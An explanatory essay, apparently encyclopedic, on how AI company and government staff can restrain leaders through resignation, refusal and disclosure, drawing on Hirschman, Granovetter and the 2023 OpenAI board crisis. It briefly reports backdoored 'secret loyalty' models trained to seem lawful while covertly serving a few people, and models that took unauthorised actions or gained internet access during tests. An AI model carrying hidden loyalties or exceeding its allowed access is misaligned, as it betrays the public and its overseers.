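# Employee exit and collective refusal as checks on AI developers and government agencies

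## How can employees check the people who run an AI project?

Employee exit and collective refusal are two ways people who build or operate powerful AI can restrain those in charge of it. Executives, ministers and generals decide what an AI system is for, but other people have to train it, connect it to data, keep it running and act on its output. If enough of those people leave, or stay and refuse to do the work, the decision fails or becomes harder to carry out. The idea is much older than AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group focused on the effects of advanced AI, observes that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going.

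Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive work. The people who control it could misuse it to break the law, repress people or take power illegitimately. Insiders, meaning anyone whose job gives them knowledge of an AI project or a role in the project or its use, might stop them. Most insiders at frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable models, now work for private companies. That could change if a government took over the most advanced work. Governments already run commercial models on secret networks.

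It is debatable whether insiders would have more power to stop misuse in a company or in a state. A company engineer can usually resign and join a rival, but she has sworn no oath to a constitution and her employer can dismiss her quickly. A soldier has a legal duty to refuse certain orders but can go to prison for refusing lawful ones.

### Exit, voice, refusal and disclosure

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave. In *Listen Closely*, a reappraisal for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Adelman considers loyalty the weakest of the three concepts, closer to a default than to a choice.

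For an employee, exit means leaving an organisation because of what it does, or credibly threatening to leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and began to have doubts when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday.

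Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by argument, petition or protest. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to give another $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, but dropped the plan after some of the company's researchers openly criticised the group. The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, gives the staff full credit, but Curi notes that a political backlash against AI was pushing executives in the same direction.

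Collective refusal is when several employees together decline a task or an order but stay in their jobs. Hirschman's nearest equivalent is the boycott, which he placed on the border between exit and voice because boycotters withdraw something of value but intend to return. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that union organisers at DeepMind want a collective agreement giving staff the right to withdraw from projects on ethical grounds, especially from technology that lets militaries automate killing. This right is still only a demand, and nobody has used it to stop a project.

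Lawful disclosure means reporting wrongdoing through a legally protected channel rather than leaking it. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites laboratory staff who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate their company. Unlike the other three checks, disclosure can be done by one person, and it works only if somebody outside the organisation is able and willing to act.

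Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. When the parents who care most about a failing public school move their children to private ones, the school loses its most persistent critics, and its officials may welcome the quiet. An AI company could likewise lose its strongest internal critics if its most worried researchers leave. The loss is greater when people leave without speaking publicly. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, resigned in late 2018 over disagreements with President Trump. Adelman recounts that Mattis then refrained from public criticism until June 2020, when he condemned the use of force against protesters near the White House. Other prominent figures followed him, but by then Mattis had been out of the chain of command for about a year and a half.

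The option to leave can also strengthen employees' voice. Adelman traces part of Hirschman's thinking to James Steuart, an eighteenth-century economist who noticed that European rulers began to treat bankers better once bankers could move their money abroad. Rulers listened because the bankers could leave, so the bankers rarely had to. A departure can also help those who remain speak up. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still working there endorsed his concerns, according to Curi.

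Employees often try voice before exit. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes spending months trying to stop Google from signing its Pentagon contract. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and drafted a framework that, by his account, no one evaluated. Turner left after Google signed the contract.

### Six conditions

Hirschman offered no formal model of how loyalty and what people stand to lose by leaving or speaking up combine to determine their response, so his scheme cannot by itself predict when employees will get their way. Six conditions help predict this, and the same six apply to groups as different as the majority of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in a 2023 letter and the crew of a nuclear missile silo.

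1. Insiders know what is happening. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them in October 2026, argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else. That is plausible for the training and testing of a model. It is much less so for what a customer does with the model afterwards. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have limited knowledge of how the Pentagon deploys its AI, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of the broadcaster's interviews. Compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing secret work so that each person knows only what their task requires, widens the gap.

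2. They recognise it as wrong. People who share an employer, and even a sense of alarm, may object to different things. Biddle contrasts Liguori, whose complaint was about present military contracts, with the wave of researchers who quit because they feared that AI might someday turn against humanity. A leader who faces two groups of objectors can sometimes satisfy one and ignore the other.

3. They are hard to replace. The Brookings essay rests its whole case on this. Its author reports an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that had since grown, and argues that losing staff can be fatal to an AI laboratory in a way that it is not to an ordinary technology firm. Pay fits the claim: Curi puts the packages for the most elite researchers in 2025 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But the same essay concedes that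 leaders control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others take the places of those who resign. It also dates from early 2025, and AI has since taken over a good deal of the work that made these people scarce.

4. They can coordinate. Signing a letter is the easy end of this. About a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms put their names to a petition to the US government in July 2026, as Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported. A durable organisation takes longer. After talks on voluntary recognition failed, two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, for a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The union would represent roughly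 1,000 people by that account and 1,200 by Steinhorn's. The two supporters who talked to Steinhorn did so anonymously, and their hope was that a little over half the office would vote.

5. They can bear the cost. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear for their careers if they speak. Google's answer was that it has safe channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. At OpenAI the cost became visible on 1 October 2026, when the company fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They dispute the dismissals and deny having been the source of a leak to the press. Whoever is right about that, the effect on other staff does not depend on it. If conduct that seemed normal last month can end a career this month, as the three put it, nobody knows where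 the line is.

6. They have somewhere to go or someone to tell. For a scarce researcher the first half looks easy, since a rival will usually hire her, and researchers who quit OpenAI went on to found Anthropic. It is harder when rivals do the same thing. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, named eight companies on 1 May 2026 as parties to agreements on AI for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) relates. Besides Google, they included OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. An engineer who leaves Google over military work has fewer places to go than the job market suggests.

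The first two conditions are essential, because without them nobody objects. The others can partly make up for one another. A few irreplaceable employees may succeed without a mass movement, and a large group of replaceable employees may succeed if they act together and have savings or a strike fund.

Even when all six hold, employees may lack leverage because the disputed decision is worth more to leaders than the loss employees can impose on them. Brockman gave up a donation after internal objections, but the same kind of objection did not persuade Google to give up a Pentagon contract, which brings revenue and political favour.

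### Who can quit, who can lose the job and who can go to prison

The costs in the fifth condition depend heavily on the insider's legal position. The table outlines that position in the United States for the four kinds of insider that matter most. A cleared employee is someone with a security clearance, which is the government's revocable permission to see classified information.

| Insider | Freedom to quit | Who can end the job | What can lead to prison |
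|---|---|---|---|
| Private employee | Yes, usually at once | The employer, for almost any reason that the law does not forbid | Taking trade secrets, but not refusing to work |
| Cleared employee of a contractor | Yes, though the duty of secrecy continues afterwards | The employer, or in practice the government, by withdrawing the clearance | Disclosing classified information without authority |
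| Civil servant | Yes | The agency, through a formal procedure for most career staff; the president, at will, for most political appointees | Striking, or disclosing classified information without authority |
| Soldier | No, not before the term of service ends; an officer may ask to resign, but the service can decline | The service, by discharge | Disobeying a lawful order, absence without leave, mutiny |

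All four groups can work on the same system. When the Pentagon runs a Google model on a classified network, Google's engineers have trained it, a contractor's staff with security clearances may install and maintain it, civil servants buy it and write the rules for its use, and soldiers act on its output. Each group knows different things. The engineers, for example, understand the model but may never learn what the soldiers use it for.

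Private employees, civil servants and soldiers differ in when refusing work can lead to prison. Private employees who refuse a project together risk dismissal, though US labour law protects some kinds of group action. Civil servants commit a crime if they stop work together, but each may resign immediately. Soldiers face punishment even for refusing individually, unless the order was unlawful. The penalties for breaking secrecy also differ. Liguori broke a contract when she talked to the BBC, for which the usual remedy is a lawsuit. Had she described classified work, she could have faced prosecution.

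Government employees can still be the stronger check in some cases. Career civil servants are harder to fire arbitrarily than a researcher at OpenAI. Officials and soldiers are also often much closer to the act they would be refusing to carry out, while an engineer who resigns in protest may have finished her part of the work a year earlier.

### Three kinds of misuse

What insiders can do also depends on what their leaders are attempting.

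A leader may give a plainly illegal order, such as to point an AI surveillance system at the political opposition or to send armed drones against peaceful demonstrators. Lawyers call an order manifestly unlawful when a person of ordinary sense would recognise that it is illegal, so that obedience is no defence. The first two conditions are met here, because whoever receives the order knows about it and the law has already settled that it is wrong. The remaining obstacles are what the employee may suffer for refusing and the chance that the next person will comply. Forethought imagines a military version in which no next person is needed. Officials buy robots to replace soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal command.

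Much of the current conflict concerns uses that are lawful but dangerous. According to 王, Google's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose", and adds that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human ...". Under such terms, the customer does not need the developer's permission for a particular use, and Kirsch complained that Google seemed to have no veto. Staff who object to a lawful use cannot point to a broken law, so they have to persuade colleagues, who may sincerely disagree, that it is still intolerable. Laws that protect people who report crimes may not cover them.

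Forethought gives an example in which a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the human engineers ask for ethical limits as well, and management overrules them, citing productivity. No one commits a crime, but the company ends up with an AI workforce that will do unethical things on request, including things that could later help someone seize power.

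The hardest case for employees is a secret scheme known to very few. Forethought's main example is a secret loyalty, in which developers train a model to appear to serve the law and the public while it covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. Almost everyone on the project could be honest, well paid, irreplaceable and ready to walk out, but they would not know there was anything to petition against or resign over. The only people who could act would be the few in the plot, whom its leader will have picked for their loyalty, and anyone who stumbles on evidence, such as an engineer who finds unexplained training data. Secrecy also makes the scheme more fragile than an open policy, since one person with proof and a safe place to take it could end it. This assumes that the plotters still need human help. In Forethought's version, a chief executive has already replaced the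 staff with obedient AI and directs that AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing.

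## When does a threat to resign or refuse succeed?

Leaders give way to a threat of resignation when they expect to lose more from the resignations than the disputed decision is worth to them. The simplest estimate of that loss is the number of people who would leave, times the months it takes to replace each one, times what each person's work brings in per month beyond their pay. Pay is subtracted because the employer stops paying people who leave.

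Suppose 50 researchers threaten to quit over a contract worth $200 million to their company. Replacing each of them takes six months, and each contributes $1 million a month beyond their pay. If they quit, the company would lose 50 × 6 × $1 million, or $300 million, so it does better to drop the contract. It would do better to keep the contract if only 30 researchers threatened to quit, or if replacing each of the 50 took three months.

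| What changes | Expected loss | Value of the decision | Leaders' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 million | $200 million | Give way |
| Replacement takes three months | $150 million | $200 million | Go ahead |
| Leaders expect only half the signers to leave | $150 million | $200 million | Go ahead |
| The decision is worth $1 billion | $300 million | $1 billion | Go ahead |

In the last case, 167 people would have to leave before the loss outweighed the decision.

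This calculation simplifies the real losses. Losing ten engineers who run a training cluster together may do far more than ten times the damage of losing one, because everyone else's work stops without theirs. Leaders may also fear that giving in once will invite more demands, which makes holding firm worth more to them than the contract itself.

Refusing a task usually harms the employer less than resigning, because the employees keep doing other work. But unlike a resignation, a refusal can be repeated. In an online discussion, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, one participant guesses that an AI company would rarely fire someone who declined to make its models more capable. The participant expects the company to sideline them instead, because keeping a less useful employee would do it less harm than firing someone who would then be seen as a martyr.

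Employees most easily win concessions that require little of the employer. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but kept the programme.

### How scarce are AI researchers?

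Of the three terms in the calculation, AI staff have usually relied on replacement time for leverage. Brookings notes that frontier research often requires doctoral-level training, which takes years. By early 2025, standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. Such high pay is good evidence that these researchers are scarce, because companies would not offer it to people they could quickly replace.

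Most employees of a frontier developer are not hard to replace. In July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 10,500 staff at OpenAI and 5,600 at Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned that autumn, described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI must therefore have hired most of its workforce since early 2023, which suggests that it can fill ordinary posts quickly.

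The wider job market has also become worse for employees. Tech companies laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026, by Bansal's account, and Meta alone cut about a tenth of its workforce in May. Dan Freedman, a union member who has been an engineer at Google for 14 years, told her that colleagues used to have several other jobs to turn to and no longer do. People who have already been laid off have no work to withhold. More than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a joint letter asking for better severance. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, and when they sent those, nothing happened.

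Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes the decline in tech workers' power mainly to AI. The claim that scarcity gives workers leverage is probably still true of a few hundred people across the industry. It was always weaker for the thousands who work alongside them, and the layoffs have weakened it further.

### Why people who agree may not act

People also have to make the threat together, and a group can fail to do this even when almost everyone in it is willing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins.

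An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues who must walk out before that employee will. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 walks out alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have left. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would walk out, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two colleagues to leave.

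The two workforces are almost identical, yet one would revolt while in the other only one employee would protest. An employer may therefore be able to prevent a walkout by frightening or placating just a few of the people most willing to join early. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni could have had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

Granovetter's employees can see who is acting, but not who would like to act. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for people misstating their real views because honesty would hurt them. If enough people do this, even the objectors don't know how many of them there are. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

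One remedy is for an organiser to verify that each signer works at the company, then publish the total without the names. A February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees against the Pentagon's demands on AI companies let verified signers stay anonymous. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's reasoning that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In the stalled workforce, a small effect from anonymity is enough. If it lowers every threshold above zero by one, two people are ready to follow the first, and the remaining 97 then join.

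Leaders who see only an anonymous total learn how many people object, but they learn little about how many would give up their jobs, or whether those people are the ones the company can't spare.

Conditional pledges come closer to a real threat. Each employee promises to resign once a set number have signed, and the organiser keeps the names secret until then. Suppose everyone in the stalled workforce receives a pledge that binds only if all 100 sign. Even the most cautious person, with a threshold of 99, can sign safely because she will never have to leave with fewer than 99 others. All 100 then sign and leave, although nobody's threshold has changed.

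If the trigger is 100 signatures, a single holdout can block the whole plan. If it is 60, the 60 people with thresholds of 59 or below sign, and the other 40 then join one by one. A lower trigger is easier to reach but guarantees leaders a smaller loss. A pledge also cannot force anyone to follow through, and an employer that hears of one can offer bonuses or start recruiting before enough people have signed.

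Signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than threatening to resign or refuse work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that signers of the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, and that senior executives were among them. Signing therefore probably didn't feel very dangerous. Even so, the first evening's signers made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's listed staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz. He adds that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. The signers didn't threaten their employers with any loss, so the petition is poor evidence of how many would quit.

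### When the boldest leave first

Granovetter's model gives more reason for Hirschman's worry that exit drains an organisation of its critics. In the earlier example, all 100 employees would walk out. But if the person with threshold 0 resigns quietly before the dispute begins, the person with threshold 1 sees nobody acting and stays, and so does everyone else. If the person with threshold 0 instead resigns publicly, and her colleagues treat that as the first act of protest, the other 99 follow her.

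OpenAI lost many of the researchers most worried about safety in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in May. At least eight more people followed, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His warning reached the public, but he could no longer take part in the company's internal arguments.

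In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined senior US officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 and found that only about one in ten protested publicly. Those who did seldom held high office again. British ministers protested publicly far more often, largely because, Weisband and Franck argue, they kept their seats in Parliament after resigning, which gave them an audience and a fair chance of returning to government. American officials went back to private careers in which a reputation for loyalty was valuable.

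AI researchers are more like the American officials, since their next job will probably be with another AI company. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving or make any specific charge for the company to answer. CNN (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

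### The safety resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon was much more explicit. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that researchers at both companies see the dangers but carry on because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a choice alone.

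Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had no future employer there to offend. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. His resignation was therefore a protest against the company's direction rather than a report of wrongdoing.

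Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that none of those warnings spread as far. He attributes the post's reach more to the political moment than to its argument. Someone deciding whether to resign can't count on an audience that large.

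Coxon's colleagues did respond. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. He explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation prompted him to speak sooner than he had planned. This looks like the start of one of Granovetter's chains, except that colleagues followed Coxon in speaking openly rather than in resigning, and Hubinger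 and Marks kept their jobs.

Hubinger's explanation was that Anthropic "is trying its best", even though it has no plan yet for controlling AI much smarter than people. Benton describes a more general reason, which is that safety researchers fear less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. In an interview that The Bhutanese carried, Coxon called the mood fatalism. He said many colleagues had agreed with him about the risks but accepted the race as a fact and wanted to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

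If anyone could do a researcher's job equally well, her resignation would do the company little harm, but her staying would achieve little too. The prospect of being replaced is a good reason to stay only if her successor would be as skilled and less careful. Such a successor is plausible for someone who decides how strictly to test a model, and much less so for someone whose work mainly makes the model more powerful.

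Robinson had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

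Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called on everyone who truly prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and that these are real reasons to stay, but argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He invites those who leave to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. His appeal is therefore partly recruitment, though that does not count against his argument.

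Safety staff are the most likely to answer his appeal, which is a problem because if they alone leave, the companies lose some of their most careful employees and hardly any of their speed. If as many pretraining researchers like Coxon left instead, it would hurt the companies more and their safety work less.

The debate was still going in November. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause in AI development, objected to campaigners who put all their effort into persuading people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting loudly obviously works. Quitting loudly does work as publicity, but its effect on the companies is much harder to find.

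Both companies had paused some training before Coxon resigned, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among staff. OpenAI nonetheless began training a much stronger model on 28 August. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause ended before Robinson's essay appeared. No public evidence shows either company changing a decision because one of these people left.

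This outcome is consistent with the bargaining account. Coxon and Robinson had already gone when they spoke, so the companies could not keep them by giving way. The critics were also asking for about the largest concession the companies could make. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that Nolan put at close to $2 trillion, which depends on staying at the front of the race. Even leaders with doubts were reluctant to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to go on at full speed for much longer, yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives were asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China would not join it. With so much at stake, a few resignations give staff very little leverage.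 To win such a concession, they would have to put the company's survival in doubt, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave at once.

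## Why did the OpenAI staff letter of 2023 succeed?

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back and three of the four directors were leaving the board, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit.

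### Five days in November

The dismissal began with complaints from senior insiders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for three fellow directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He hid the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. All four directors voted to dismiss Altman.

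They chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and told her the night before. Murati told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it, according to GeekWire, citing court filings. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat. He and a handful of researchers resigned the same day.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues. The directors meanwhile discussed merging with Anthropic, but Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and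 members of their team.

The staff letter became public on Monday. Its signers threatened to move to Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier, was among them.

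The board still held out on Monday night. On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman negotiated over new directors while texting candidates' names to Microsoft's executives, who vetoed some. Late that evening, California time, OpenAI announced his return with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo stayed and Altman had to accept an investigation.

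### A job for everyone at Microsoft

At first the directors seemed unusually hard to threaten. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

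Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff meant that if OpenAI collapsed, Altman would go on building the same technology with the same people, at a company with no non-profit board above him. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the work would not have had to start again. The offer made the staff more likely to carry out their threat to leave. It also left the board with much less to gain from dismissing Altman, because doing so would no longer keep him away from AGI.

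Toner's testimony supports this explanation. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes her as saying that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, and that it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible. Because she gave way, Toner has some reason to emphasize the pressure she was under. But she was one of the few people who had to make the decision, and her testimony is the best evidence for any of the causes.

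The staff might not have gone to Microsoft. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report in which current and former employees called the move a bluff. They thought Microsoft was slow, and its promise to match their pay was only verbal. Keeping that promise would have been expensive. According to a report by The Information that Siegler quotes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's share. The lower figure is more than $30 million per employee.

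Nadella didn't much want the OpenAI staff either, testifying that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching them go to a competitor. Other employers were also trying to recruit them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. The directors couldn't find out how many employees were bluffing about leaving without risking the company.

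### Non-compete law

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California's Business and Professions Code voids such clauses, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for clauses of limited scope. OpenAI's Californian staff could therefore lawfully promise to start work at another AI developer within days.

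English courts, by contrast, enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its staff in Britain to non-competes lasting up to a year. A similar letter in London would have been a much weaker threat, because a rival could not have put all the signers to work at once.

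No witness named this law as a reason the board gave way. The staff probably couldn't have made such an immediate threat without it, but the law can't explain why this letter succeeded where others failed, since it protects every AI researcher in California.

### The share sale

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy their shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it almost certain to fail without Altman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that each key employee's holdings would have been worth more than $10 million. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

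Staff certainly had a financial motive to sign, but it is much harder to tell how many people it moved. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, testified that she supported Altman's return because she thought the company would otherwise disintegrate (Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*). Sutskever said that he had not worried about losing his equity, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports him saying that he signed to save the company. People who wanted to save the company and people who wanted to protect their shares would have signed the same letter, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed for each reason.

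### Executives who helped to run the campaign

Murati was the first to sign the staff's letter. In texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board, so he had a say in the timing of a letter on which his job depended. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the directors seemed close to resigning and that "Ilya signed our petition". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors had also heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup".

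The texts are strong evidence that management helped to organise the revolt, but much weaker evidence that management created it. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. The executives helped these employees coordinate and made it safer to sign, since few employees fear punishment for signing a letter that the chief technology officer has already signed.

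### A board that explained little

The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from the directors either. The directors had Sutskever's memo, but the staff did not. Lightcap told employees that the firing was caused by a breakdown in communication rather than malfeasance or a safety problem.

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Lopatto (2026) reported from Toner's testimony that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side. Much of the memo rested on what Murati had told Sutskever, who had not checked her claims with the other people involved.

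A fuller explanation might have kept some staff from signing, particularly if it had come from Murati. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she could influence them herself.

Murati later testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed a safety review, repeating one of the central complaints against him, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. She added that she had backed his return because OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The board's silence almost certainly hurt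 it, but Murati's testimony suggests that even people who knew the case against Altman might have signed the letter.

### Pressure from colleagues

The letter listed its signers by name, and by Monday afternoon so many employees had signed that a missing name was easier to notice than a signature. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the result to communist elections in which the ruling party won 99% of the vote. The commenter reasoned that if Altman returned, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for him.

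That is an outsider's guess, but some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressed to sign. The Irish Times also reported that staff pressured Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. These reports don't show how many people signed reluctantly. Social pressure best explains the last couple of hundred signatures, which fits the threshold model, in which the most cautious people join once most of their colleagues have. It explains much less about the first 500, and a threat by 500 of 770 employees might have been enough.

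### Did the staff provide a check or defeat one?

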